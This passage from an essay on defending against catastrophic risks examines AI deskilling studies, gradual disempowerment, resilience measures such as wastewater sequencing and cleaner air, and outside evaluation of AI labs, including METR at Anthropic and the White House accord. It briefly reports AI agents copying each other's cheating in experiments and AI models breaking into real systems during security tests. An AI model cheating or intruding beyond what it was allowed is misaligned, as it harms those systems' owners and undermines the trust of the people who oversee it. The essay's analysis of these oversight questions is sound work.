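Lost skill may not fully explain the fall in the Polish doctors' unaided detection rate. Even with the AI, they found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved unaided before it arrived. AI can raise detection considerably. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews one randomised trial in which the rate rose from 40.4% to 54.8%. Perhaps the later Polish patients had fewer adenomas, in which case the doctors lost less skill than the figures suggest.

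A Norwegian trial then tested how doctors perform once the AI is taken away. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies and recorded how often the doctors found a polyp at least five millimetres across.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
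| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant change in either group's unaided performance. Six doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed about the same.

Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. The loss of skill may therefore be temporary. That would encourage anyone planning to switch off a protective system, but it would also mean that staff performed worst just after the switch-off, when an attacker who knew the date could take advantage.

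The Norwegian trial does not rule out a lasting loss. Three of the seven less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the final phase. The uncertainty range for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, almost as large as the Polish one. Another study that Pedersen and colleagues cite found no decline in unaided detection over three years, but those doctors may have been improving with experience anyway.

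All these doctors had learned to do the job before they used the AI in the study. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for people who perform ultrasound scans, warns that trainees who learn only with AI may never learn to notice when it is wrong. The review acknowledges there is no direct evidence of this among sonographers. But an organisation can lose a skill even if none of its staff forget it, because those who have the skill leave and their replacements may never have learned it. If a tenth of a screening service's specialists leave each year, 35% of those who worked there before the AI will remain after ten years, and 12% after twenty.

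AI can also teach people to work without it. In *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance*, trainees practised stitching kidney wounds with a surgical robot while an AI showed them how an expert would move. They did better than a control group even when the guidance was off, and were ahead on six key measures in the final test.

Screening software might also train the specialists who use it, over years of use, if it shows them which part of a DNA sequence is dangerous and why, instead of only returning "denied".

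### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, describes how people could lose control of their institutions without a coup or a rebellious AI. Governments, companies and cultural institutions serve people partly because they need people as taxpayers, soldiers, workers, customers and audiences. If AI can fill those roles better or more cheaply, each institution has a reason to replace people, and one that refuses may lose out to its competitors. People might keep the vote, but a government that got its revenue from AI companies and used robots as police would have less reason to listen to voters. Losses in one area would make losses in another harder to reverse, because people with less money would have less political influence with which to change the economy.

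Protective oversight could remove a check on bad laws without anyone deciding to abolish it. Detectives rely on witnesses, and witnesses who think a law is unjust can say they saw nothing. If the government learned everything from sensors, the police would no longer need to ask witnesses, and that check would disappear.

This is an argument, not a measurement. It is well known that governments tend to be less responsive if they live on oil revenue instead of taxes, but that does not tell us how much influence people would lose to AI, or whether courts and elections could protect them. Pensioners do little paid work and still have a great deal of political power in most democracies. (They also have children and grandchildren whom the economy still needs, so their example is only partly reassuring.)

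Some experimental evidence suggests that institutions will be tempted to rely on AI without human experts. In a randomised trial that Sánchez describes, doctors diagnosing written cases scored 76% with access to the AI model GPT-4 and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%. A hospital manager who looked only at those scores might conclude that the doctors were making the results worse. But this was a single trial with written cases, so it provides little evidence about treating actual patients.

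In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) tries to model the argument mathematically. "Policy myopia" is the habit of attending to visible crises and neglecting slow dangers. Sahoo argues that AI systems that reward attention will make the habit worse, that each crisis will take money and experts away from prevention, and that officials will hand more decisions to AI as their own expertise declines. Eventually, Sahoo argues, nobody will be able to challenge the AI or update the values people built into it decades earlier.

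In the model, an institution's ability to challenge AI recommendations, *C*, changes each year as follows:

next year's *C* = *C* × (1 − 0.08*D* − 0.09*u*)

Here *D* is the share of decisions that the institution delegates to AI, and *u* is 1 if its human capacity goes unused and 0 otherwise. If the institution delegates everything and its experts sit idle, it loses 17% of its remaining capacity a year, and half is gone in under four years. Sahoo's simulations reach a point of no return after 15 to 20 years. With slower rates of loss it takes 40 to 50 years, and with faster ones 8 to 12.

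Sahoo's equation has no term for hiring or training, so capacity can only fall or stay the same, and any steady loss will eventually cross any threshold. Sahoo treats the fact that capacity reaches the threshold at every rate tested as a robust result, but it follows from the assumption that capacity declines. The rates are also assumptions, which Sahoo bases partly on studies of outsourcing and the privatisation of prisons.

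The one check against real data is unreliable. Sahoo reports that US federal spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, or from about 86% to 52% of all federal spending. But the federal government spent about $2.7 trillion in 2007, so $150 billion was closer to 5%.

Some of Sahoo's practical suggestions do not depend on the model. Governments could track how long experts stay in prevention jobs and how often officials challenge an AI's recommendations. If officials challenge the AI less often, they might have given up, or the AI might have improved. Governments could help distinguish between these explanations by deliberately inserting a few bad recommendations and checking whether anyone objects.

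### Expiry dates

An expiry date puts the burden of winning a vote on those who want to keep a system, rather than on those who want to end it. In the invented example, ending the system after 20 years reduced the risk over the century from 27% to 8%. But the date has to shut down the system itself, not only end the law that authorizes it. When Section 702 expired, the collection continued.

Patell and Guest describe two reasons why rivals might not believe a promise of restraint, and both apply to a promise to switch off a protective system. The government that has to keep the promise may be far more powerful than the one that made it, and so have more to gain from breaking it and less to fear from objectors. It may also consist of different people with different aims. To make the promise more credible, an operator could put money in escrow and lose it if the system ran past its agreed end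 date. That might work well against a company, but losing the deposit would matter little to a government that controlled everyone's movements.

In a democracy, dependence is probably the more common threat to an expiry date. Legislators who believe that people can't do the work themselves will renew the system every time, even if they dislike it. Well before the vote, they should therefore find out whether people can manage without it. A sensible shutdown would be gradual. Staff could first work unaided while the AI checked their decisions, and the AI would be shut down only after their performance had recovered.

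### Practice without the system

Regular drills would provide some of that information. One day a month, specialists at a DNA supplier could screen every order by hand, including some dangerous sequences that a tester had planted. The AI could run in the background and stop any real threat they missed. The staff might relax because they knew it was there, so the drill would slightly understate or overstate how well they would do on their own, depending on how seriously they took it.

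A few planted orders a year would not reveal much. Suppose the specialists used to catch 90% of dangerous orders and now catch 80%, so they miss twice as many. The tester would need about 200 planted orders before the decline and 200 after to have an 80% chance of noticing it. A large supplier could manage that, but a small one would have to pool its results with other suppliers.

Drills measure skill better than they maintain it. To stay in practice, people probably need to do some of the real work, which reduces protection somewhat if the AI is better at it. If the AI catches 95% of threats and specialists catch 85%, giving the specialists a tenth of the cases lowers the overall rate to 94%. One extra miss per hundred threats may be acceptable if it keeps people able to take over from the AI, unless each miss could start a pandemic. The specialists could instead decide first and have the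 AI check their decisions, which would avoid most of the extra misses but take more of the specialists' time.

AI often frees time for staff to practise without it. In a Swedish trial that Sánchez reviews, AI support cut the work of reading breast scans by 44% and raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women. A hospital could spend the saved hours on unaided practice or employ fewer radiologists. Employing fewer is cheaper every year until the AI fails, so someone would have to protect the practice from budget cuts. Sahoo proposes constitutionally protected budgets for prevention that only a supermajority could change. That seems excessive for a hospital, but a licence to run a screening service could require a minimum number of trained staff.

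### Rival systems

A society that uses several protective systems from different makers can drop one without losing all its protection. If two systems each have an independent 1% chance of failing in a given year, the chance that both fail in the same year is 0.01%. If both run on the same AI model, that chance could be close to 1%. Competing systems can also expose each other's mistakes, unless they copy them, as the agents in Vaid's experiments copied each other's cheating.

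Competition gives people more power over each supplier, but it does not preserve their ability to do the work themselves. A country might be free to choose among three AI screening services and still be helpless if it lost all of them.

Caplan's argument about succession suggests that rival countries matter even more than rival products. An independent neighbour can shelter dissidents, show people that life could be different and pull ahead of a stagnant tyranny. But Bostrom thinks that if a single pathogen could kill billions, even one state without adequate controls would be unacceptable. Complete protection would therefore have to cover every country, which would remove one of the main things that have kept tyrannies from lasting.

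Countries could compromise by agreeing on common standards, such as which DNA sequences to screen for, while each ran its own system and kept the right to leave. That would leave gaps for attackers to find. It still looks like the better choice for dangers that a country could survive and recover from, because countries could close the gaps later but could not undo a permanent world tyranny. For a weapon that could end civilisation in one use, whether it is better depends on the values of *c* and *k*, which nobody knows.

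## Defences that do not require watching people

Resilience aims to make attacks fail or do little damage, whoever attempts them. If a pathogen released in one country would infect few people anywhere, it matters much less whether that country is outside a monitoring system. Resilience also carries less risk of lock-in, because defences such as air filters give a tyrant little help in controlling people. Against a pandemic, several defences have to work together. Somebody must notice the new disease, cleaner air and masks must slow its spread, and hospitals must keep patients alive until a vaccine arrives.

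### Early detection

Infected people shed viruses into the sewers, often before they see a doctor. *Progress and Expansion of the National Wastewater Surveillance System, United States, 2020–2024* (Mark-Carew, Bias and colleagues, 2026) describes how the CDC's network grew from 295 sampling sites to 1,871, which serve about 45% of the US population. The median time from sampling to reporting fell from 14 days in 2022 to 7 in 2024. But most of the tests are for particular pathogens. When bird flu spread among dairy cattle in 2024, the number of sites testing for that type of flu rose from 25 to 551, which was possible because scientists already knew what to look for.

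Metagenomic sequencing reads fragments of all the genetic material in a sample, so it can detect a virus nobody has seen before. *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the United States* (Justen, Rushford and colleagues, 2026) presents data from CASPER, a network that sequences wastewater this way at 27 sites serving 13 million people.

A new virus is hard to detect in a sewer because it makes up a tiny fraction of what is there. In *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses*, Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues used data from three earlier American studies to estimate the yearly cost of detecting a virus like the one that causes COVID-19 at one site. The cost varies enormously with the sewer and the laboratory's methods.

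| Study used for the estimate | Detection once 1% of people have caught the virus | Detection at 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| Most sensitive | $144,000 | $2 million |
| Middle | $271,000 | $7.9 million |
| Least sensitive | $11.8 million | Over $1 billion |

In a city of a million, 1% is 10,000 infections and 0.01% is 100. Molecular probes that pick out known respiratory viruses would reduce the lowest cost estimate to about $69,000 at either infection level. However, the probes may make the system worse at finding unexpected viruses, and finding those is the main reason to use metagenomics.

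Testing travellers may be a better way to find new pathogens. IFP proposes an American system that would cost $80 million a year, or about 24 cents per person. More than half would pay for nasal swabs at 20 airports. In IFP's simulations, these swabs revealed a new respiratory virus before 0.015% of air travellers had caught it. The rest would pay for testing aircraft wastewater and patients' samples that were negative for known pathogens. Clinics rarely do such extensive testing on their own. *Next‐Generation Sequencing in Infectious‐Disease Diagnostics* puts the price of one metagenomic test at roughly $1,000 to $3,000, and doctors often order it only after routine tests have failed.

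Speed matters as much as sensitivity. SecureBio, a non-profit that works with CASPER, needs 14 days to turn a sample into a usable result, and has a $17.2 million grant from the OpenAI Foundation to reduce this to three. The extra 11 days mean three times as many infections before anyone knows if infections double every week, and almost 13 times as many if they double every three days.

AI can help sift billions of genetic sequences. *METAGENE-1* (2025) describes a model trained on sequences from wastewater that predicts each sequence and does badly on unusual ones. An early test on 5,000 sequences from each of four sources clearly separated wastewater sequences from mouse DNA, human DNA and random letters. A virus engineered from familiar parts would be harder to spot. IFP imagines AI narrowing billions of sequences to a few hundred, predicting the shapes of the proteins they encode, and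 sending the most worrying to a person. False positives matter much less here than in systems that watch people, because a wrong flag may waste a biologist's afternoon but does not lead to a police visit.

### Cleaner indoor air

Many respiratory viruses spread through tiny particles that float in the air. When an infected person keeps breathing these particles into a room, their concentration depends on how quickly they are removed. If ventilation replaces the air twice an hour, adding a purifier equivalent to four more air changes an hour cuts the concentration by two-thirds.

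Air purifiers do not guarantee fewer infections. CIDRAP's *Can air purifiers prevent flu and COVID-19 in nursing homes?* describes research in which high-grade filters reduced levels of the COVID-19 virus by up to 99%. But when British researchers compared 48 care homes that received purifiers with 47 that did not, they found no reduction in winter respiratory infections. CIDRAP suggests that purifiers must be used properly to help. Residents may also catch viruses at close range, before a purifier across the room can clean the air.

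Trials of ultraviolet light, which can disable viruses in the air, have had mixed results. *Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care* reports a randomised trial that found no significant difference within each cycle of the study, but 12.2% fewer infections when the researchers modelled all the cycles together. *The potential effectiveness of far-UVC (222 nm) in preventing infections* reports a trial without randomisation. The apparent benefit was larger in homes with lamps only in common rooms than in homes that also had them in bedrooms, which is the opposite of what one would expect if the lamps caused the benefit.

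A French trial that was due to run until April 2026 should give a clearer answer. *Efficacy of ultraviolet germicidal irradiation (UVGI) devices* explains that researchers installed 848 devices in 12 nursing homes, some with hidden filters that block the light, so that nobody can tell which ones work.

The US government is also spending $150 million on indoor air technology, according to SEJ's *Buildings May Soon Have ‘Immune Systems’ That Fight Airborne Disease* (2026). The systems would combine sensors with software that increases ventilation or disinfection when the risk rises. Clean air is a promising defence, but the evidence from real buildings is still weak.

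### Masks, vaccines and hospitals

Good masks work better than people used to loose cloth ones might expect. American workplace regulators assume that a well-fitted respirator over the nose and mouth keeps out at least 90% of harmful particles. Supply is the main problem. In March 2020 the US stockpile held about 1% of the 3.5 billion masks that officials thought a severe pandemic would require. Stored masks also age, and filters in use clog and lose the electric charge that helps them trap particles. CIDRAP's *Washable, light-chargeable air filter shows promise for masks and air purifiers* describes a possible solution to the problems with used filters. AI adds little here, because people still have to manufacture and store the masks.

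Vaccines take longer. Regulators authorised the first COVID-19 vaccine about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome, although human trials had begun after about two. CEPI, an international vaccine fund, wants to cut the whole process to 100 days. AI mostly speeds up the design stage, which is already quick. For example, *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude designed proteins that bind to 14 targets, an early step in developing a drug. Testing and manufacturing would still take months.

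Stockpiling avoids the wait if somebody has anticipated the disease. According to Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, the country has enough smallpox vaccine for every American.

Hospital capacity determines how many people an outbreak can infect before patients start dying for lack of care. Suppose a city has 600 free beds and 5% of infected people need one for ten days. Its hospitals can cope with 1,200 new infections a day. AI could forecast demand and guide staff working outside their speciality, but patients on ventilators still need nurses at the bedside. Preventing admissions can also free beds. CIDRAP's *Point-of-care respiratory virus testing in nursing homes could prevent hospital transfers* describes a Canadian trial of on-site tests, which could avert four emergency transfers per 100 nursing-home beds each season. The outbreaks were no smaller, but staff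 recognised infections sooner and started flu treatment faster.

### A full programme

The Belfer Center's *Deterrence by Resilience*, published at Harvard in August 2026, combines these defences into a national plan. Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall, who was President Biden's homeland security adviser, led the work. Its central claim is that people are less likely to attempt an attack if they expect it to fail.

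| Stage | Some of the proposals |
|---|---|
| Prevention | Test AI models for biological risks, monitor them for misuse, require DNA screening |
| Detection | Set legal deadlines for detecting outbreaks, expand sequencing, create a fund that pays out automatically in an emergency |
| Attribution | Build tools that trace an engineered pathogen to its source |
| Readiness | Keep private laboratories and factories on call, as the US military does with civilian airliners |
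| Response | Keep hospitals ready to run trials, develop prototype vaccines for the most worrying virus families |
| Resilience | Create emergency teams, hold exercises, make more drugs at home |

Deterrence works best on governments and organised groups. But defences that reduce how many people a weapon would kill may somewhat deter even people who want mass death for its own sake, since they have little reason to spend years on a weapon that would kill few. Nobody knows how many attackers would give up, and some might switch to another weapon.

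The programme still involves watching some people. It would require checks on DNA customers and monitoring for misuse of AI. The attribution tools would also draw on intelligence and police databases, and on a library of the technical signatures of laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. These measures are more intrusive than air filters but far narrower than reading everybody's messages.

### Repairing software before an attack

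This approach can work well in computer security when defenders can repair the weakness itself. In August 2025 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of a competition for AI systems that find and fix flaws in software without human help. The organisers had planted 70 flaws in widely used programs. The systems found 54 and repaired 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted.

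A software patch can reach millions of computers within hours, whereas a vaccine has to be given to each person individually. But computer owners still have to install the patch. Two months before the WannaCry attack of 2017, Microsoft released a patch for the flaw it exploited, yet the attack still disrupted British hospitals and hundreds of thousands of computers worldwide.

Attackers can use the same AI. SecureBio notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all disclosed that their models broke into other companies' real systems during security tests. Defenders have an advantage if they search their own code for flaws before releasing it. They are at a disadvantage with old equipment that nobody maintains, because attackers can now find its flaws more easily.

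### Buterin's "d/acc"

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposes speeding up technologies that help defenders more than attackers and do not concentrate power. He calls this strategy d/acc, in which "acc" stands for acceleration and "d" for defensive, decentralised, democratic and differential (speeding up some technologies more than others). In a 2023 essay quoted by Unchained, he complained that too many plans to save the world involve "giving a small group of people extreme and opaque power". A plan for an AI guardian would be an obvious example.

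A technology can meet one of the two conditions without meeting the other. A national network of cameras might be defensive, but it concentrates power. A free program for designing viruses spreads power widely, but could help attackers. Masks that people keep at home and wastewater data that anyone can analyse meet both conditions. The conference talk *The d/acc Vision* (Buterin, 2024) included biological defence, computer security and physical resilience among the fields to develop.

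Buterin also favours defence because people who can protect themselves easily depend less on a powerful ruler. His 2023 essay mentions Switzerland, where mountains made conquest difficult and helped local self-government survive.

In *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Buterin warns that "we can't just accelerate the good" (quoted in Bitcoinist) and proposes two measures besides defence (summarised by Coinlive). One is legal liability for those who use, deploy or develop AI. The other is a "soft pause", which would temporarily reduce the computing power available worldwide if AI became too dangerous. The chips would need regular permission from several international bodies, which could approve or stop all of them but could not single out one country.

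Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, praises Buterin for combining ideas that people often think are in tension. Some tension remains. A soft pause would give a few institutions great power, even if they could use it only in one way. It is also hard to sort technologies into defensive and offensive ones. AI that finds software flaws helps both attackers and defenders, and the biological data used to develop new medicines may do the same. Owens describes a plan from RAND, an American research organisation, that would restrict the riskiest data to legitimate scientists. This might protect people, but it would make the technology less open.

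### Why defence and screening multiply

Suppose somebody tries to release a virus in a country of 100 million people once every ten years on average, and every attempt succeeds unless screening stops it. Screening that stops half of attempts halves the expected number of infections. A defence that halves the number of people each infected person infects can reduce expected infections by much more or much less than half. The table uses a standard formula for how far an epidemic spreads if nothing else stops it.

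| People each case infects at first | Neither | Screening only | Defence only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 7.3 million | 3.7 million | Almost none | Almost none |
| 3 | 9.4 million | 4.7 million | 5.8 million | 2.9 million |
| 6 | 10.0 million | 5.0 million | 9.4 million | 4.7 million |

*Expected infections per year, averaged over many years.*

In the first row, the defence brings the number below one, so each outbreak dies out. In the last row, the virus still reaches nearly everyone, but more slowly.

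Screening reduces the number of successful releases, and the defence reduces the harm from each. Expected harm is the product of these two quantities, so the effects of the measures multiply. In the middle row, screening leaves 50% of the infections and the defence leaves 62%, so together they leave 31%. The multiplication would be less exact if the attackers who got past the screening were also the most skilled, because their viruses might be harder to contain.

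The table leaves out the extra time that slower spread gives for developing a vaccine. Suppose 100 people have the virus when somebody detects it, and each round of infection takes five days. A vaccine developed very quickly might be ready after 100 days. If each case infects three others, the epidemic will be nearly over by then. If each case infects 1.5, only about one million people will have caught the virus, and the vaccine could still protect the other 99 million.

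### Limits

Some attacks may be too fast or too severe for any of this, as Bostrom and Sotos warn. *Biosecurity Strategy* (Scharfman and Strahle, 2026) argues that AI helps attackers much more than defenders, because better software spreads quickly while people have to build physical defences. Early detection also helps less against the fastest diseases. *Strategies to Improve Detection of Novel Pandemic Pathogens* (Demarsh, Nascimento de Lima and colleagues, 2026) simulated three ways of finding a new disease in a military population. Environmental sampling was the fastest, but its lead over waiting for symptoms shrank when the disease spread very easily or nearly everyone infected fell ill. These are good reasons to install filters and store masks before an attack, so that they can work from the first day.

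That takes years and public money, which governments tend to withdraw when no pandemic is under way. CBS News' *New disease threats follow Trump administration's health program cuts* reports growing health risks after deep cuts to American agencies. Faust (2026) writes in *The President's 2027 Budget wants to destroy the CDC again* that the administration has again asked for large cuts, although he expects Congress to refuse, as it did the year before. Belfer's proposed emergency fund would help, but a legislature can cut that too.

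People may refuse a defence that is available. If each case would infect three others, and a vaccine prevents 90% of transmission, about 74% of people need to take it to stop the spread. If 30% refuse, each case still infects about 1.1 others and the outbreak keeps growing. Air cleaning that reduced spread by a further 20% would lower this to about 0.9. Defences that work without individual cooperation can therefore make up for some refusals, and a government may not have to decide whether to make vaccination compulsory.

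Detection can also turn into surveillance. One strategy that Demarsh and colleagues simulated relies on wearable sensors, which could leave a record of each person's health. Wastewater is much less revealing if the sample comes from enough people. Each CASPER site serves about 480,000 people on average, so a sample reveals almost nothing about any one of them. But a sample from a single apartment block might show that somebody there has an illness or uses illegal drugs. Sequencing also picks up human DNA, which IFP wants laboratories to remove before they publish the data. A law could set a minimum number of people per sample and bar the police from using the results. Such limits would be easier to pass before the police come to rely on the data.

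### Outbreaks that nobody plans

Resilience also protects people from natural epidemics and laboratory accidents. The 1918 influenza killed at least 50 million people, and HIV has killed about 40 million. No system for detecting dangerous intentions could have prevented either. *Deterrence by Resilience* covers biological incidents "whether natural, accidental, or deliberate".

The case for resilience therefore depends less on the number of would-be attackers, which nobody knows. Somebody who thinks bioterrorism will remain extremely rare has little reason to accept mass surveillance, but still has good reason to want early warning of the next pandemic. IFP believes early detection could prevent hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Even if it saved only $100 billion once a century, that would average $1 billion a year, more than ten times the cost of IFP's proposed system.

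## Stronger public institutions and AI tools for self-government

Public institutions should pay for sewage tests and stored masks, even when no disease is spreading, and decide who may use the data. They can also control dangerous technology closer to its source by regulating the few companies that make it before monitoring the many people who use it. AI can make these institutions more effective by helping citizens and legislators understand a problem and agree on what to do.

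### Regulating the makers first

A handful of companies make the most capable AI models, and hundreds of millions of people use them. With so few companies, inspectors can examine every one thoroughly, so they don't have to pick out suspects from a huge and mostly harmless population. Companies have trade secrets but no private lives. A single repair to a model can also take dangerous help away from all its users without anyone reading their conversations. (The two approaches can overlap, since a regulator may order a company to monitor its users.)

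A licence gives outsiders the most power, because a company may not sell its product until a public authority agrees. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) examines how the FDA, the American medicines regulator, licenses medical devices that use AI. Makers must show that a device is safe and works, and the FDA can later recall it or withdraw its authorisation. Rost rates the FDA's accountability as strong, the highest of four grades, though the grades are one person's judgement. By early 2025 the FDA had authorised over 1,250 such devices, 76% of them in radiology, but none that used generative AI. Testing everything that a general-purpose chatbot might help someone do is much harder than testing whether software finds tumours.

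Liability makes a company pay after its product has done harm. This encourages precautions without requiring a regulator to know which ones are best, but it works badly for very large disasters. Suppose a precaution costs $50 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster from 0.2% to 0.1%. It is worth taking, because it prevents $100 million of expected damage a year. But a company with assets of $10 billion cannot lose more than that, so the precaution saves it only $10 million a year, and it has a financial reason not to take it. Compulsory insurance would help, but only for losses the insurer can afford to cover.

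In an audit, an outsider checks whether a company meets a standard or keeps its own promises. An embedded evaluator does similar work from inside the company over a longer period, with access close to an employee's.

### METR inside Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the company had started giving employee-level access to METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models. A Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), describes the terms. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can make METR remove information in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data and details of how Anthropic builds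 its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

These terms are looser than those for METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. For that report, companies had to approve any non-public information before METR could disclose it.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Faster progress leaves everyone else less time to prepare for how people could misuse the next model. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the evaluators did the equivalent of about two and a half full-time jobs for eleven weeks, holding about fifteen interviews and studying internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March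 2024 and October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

The public learned things from METR that it would not have learned from Anthropic. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version, which METR could read, put the central estimate just below two and described a higher true figure as plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Its willingness to publish this suggests that it was not just trying to please Anthropic.

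The public still cannot check the work, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. A British House of Commons committee asked about the removals in November. White (2026) replied for the company on 4 December, in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, that it could not give the committee the full report because the missing information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". One remedy would be to let a few legislators, who do not develop AI models themselves, read the full version in confidence, as members of intelligence committees do with secret documents.

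Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few people and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, it does not take payment for its assessments but accepts free access and computing from the companies. Anthropic has compared its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Karpf (2026) objects in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank examiners have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties.

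Karpf and Gyges are right that METR cannot stop anything. Its influence comes from what it publishes and from the embarrassment Anthropic would face if it threw METR out after a critical report. That might be enough to correct a misleading number, but probably not to stop a profitable model.

Financial conflicts of interest may become a larger problem as more firms start evaluating AI. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in this kind of evaluation. Accenture also helps businesses use AI, so it has commercial reasons to stay on good terms with AI companies. Financial auditing had a similar weakness. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other services to it.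 Andersen then failed to expose the fraud that bankrupted Enron the next year. Congress later barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit. Anthropic acknowledges that there is still no settled way to fund AI evaluators, and no standard for what they should see or how they should report it.

OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, outside teams examined whether the model could work alone for long periods, deceive people, help to plan laboratory work and attack computer systems, among other things. These teams use their own methods, and their results supplement OpenAI's tests. Such testing can show what a model can do, but an embedded evaluator can also watch how the company decides to respond.

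### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) lists four layers of protection: technical controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and oversight by company boards.

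The accord had no dates until December, when the companies agreed to some. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets them out:

| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | A team of its own staff that checks the safety of its models |
| End of December 2026 | An auditor from outside the company |
| End of December 2026 | A public timetable for technical safety controls |
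| End of January 2027 | Minimum standards within the company for those controls |
| End of January 2027 | If possible, a meeting at which independent directors check whether the company is keeping its promises |

Stan points out that there is no deadline for finishing an audit, so a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract. The arrangement is still better than having no auditor, and it brings in companies that had been less open than Anthropic. It could also help Congress make audits compulsory, since an existing practice is easier to require than a new one.

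The government does some testing itself. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to share early versions of their models with the Commerce Department before release, according to giga.law's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. An executive order in June added a voluntary framework for government reviews of advanced models, but the administration kept it confidential. *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from a group of advocates, asked the president in September to publish it. Officials may have good reasons to hide the exact test questions, but it is harder to see why they should hide what the government is testing for or what happens if a model fails.

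### Amodei's proposals and the charge of capture

Anthropic's chief executive would make much of this compulsory. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines a law with five elements:

- Companies would have to assess the risks of their models.
- Outsiders would test the models and audit the companies.
- Embedded evaluators would work inside the companies.
- A speed limit would keep AI from improving itself without people in the loop. A company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.
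- The government could block training that it considered too risky.

Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reported that David Sacks, an adviser to the president, called the plan "regulatory capture". The Patriot Post's *Amodei Says, ‘Regulate Me, Please!’* (2026) likewise asks who would benefit most. The worry extends beyond the American right. Noah (2026) had argued in The New Republic's *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* that Trump was a fool to say no regulation was needed, but that Anthropic and OpenAI should not be left to design the rules.

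The charge has some merit. Compliance costs of $20 million a year would barely affect a company with $20 billion in revenue but would close a start-up with $20 million. Legislators can mostly solve this by exempting developers whose models are far less capable than the leading ones. The waiting period is a subtler problem, because if every leading company has to slow down equally, the one in front stays in front. Karpf also notes that Amodei's worries have not led him to delay selling Anthropic's shares to the public.

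But a rule can be good even if its author profits from it, as with the DNA suppliers who want their competitors to screen orders too. It seems more useful to ask who would write the detailed standards, who would pay the evaluators, and whether the government could punish Anthropic as easily as its rivals. Sacks would turn out to have been right if the companies ended up controlling all three.

The arrangements differ most in what they allow outsiders to stop:

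| Arrangement | What outsiders can see | What they can publish | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see | Their own reports, minus removals in agreed categories | Nothing |
| Auditors under the accord | Not fixed by the deadlines | Not fixed by the deadlines | Nothing |
| Amodei's proposed law | Models and company practices | Depends on the final bill | The government could block risky training |
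| FDA approval of devices | The maker's evidence of safety | Summaries of decisions and reports of harm | Sale of the device |

### The Habermas Machine

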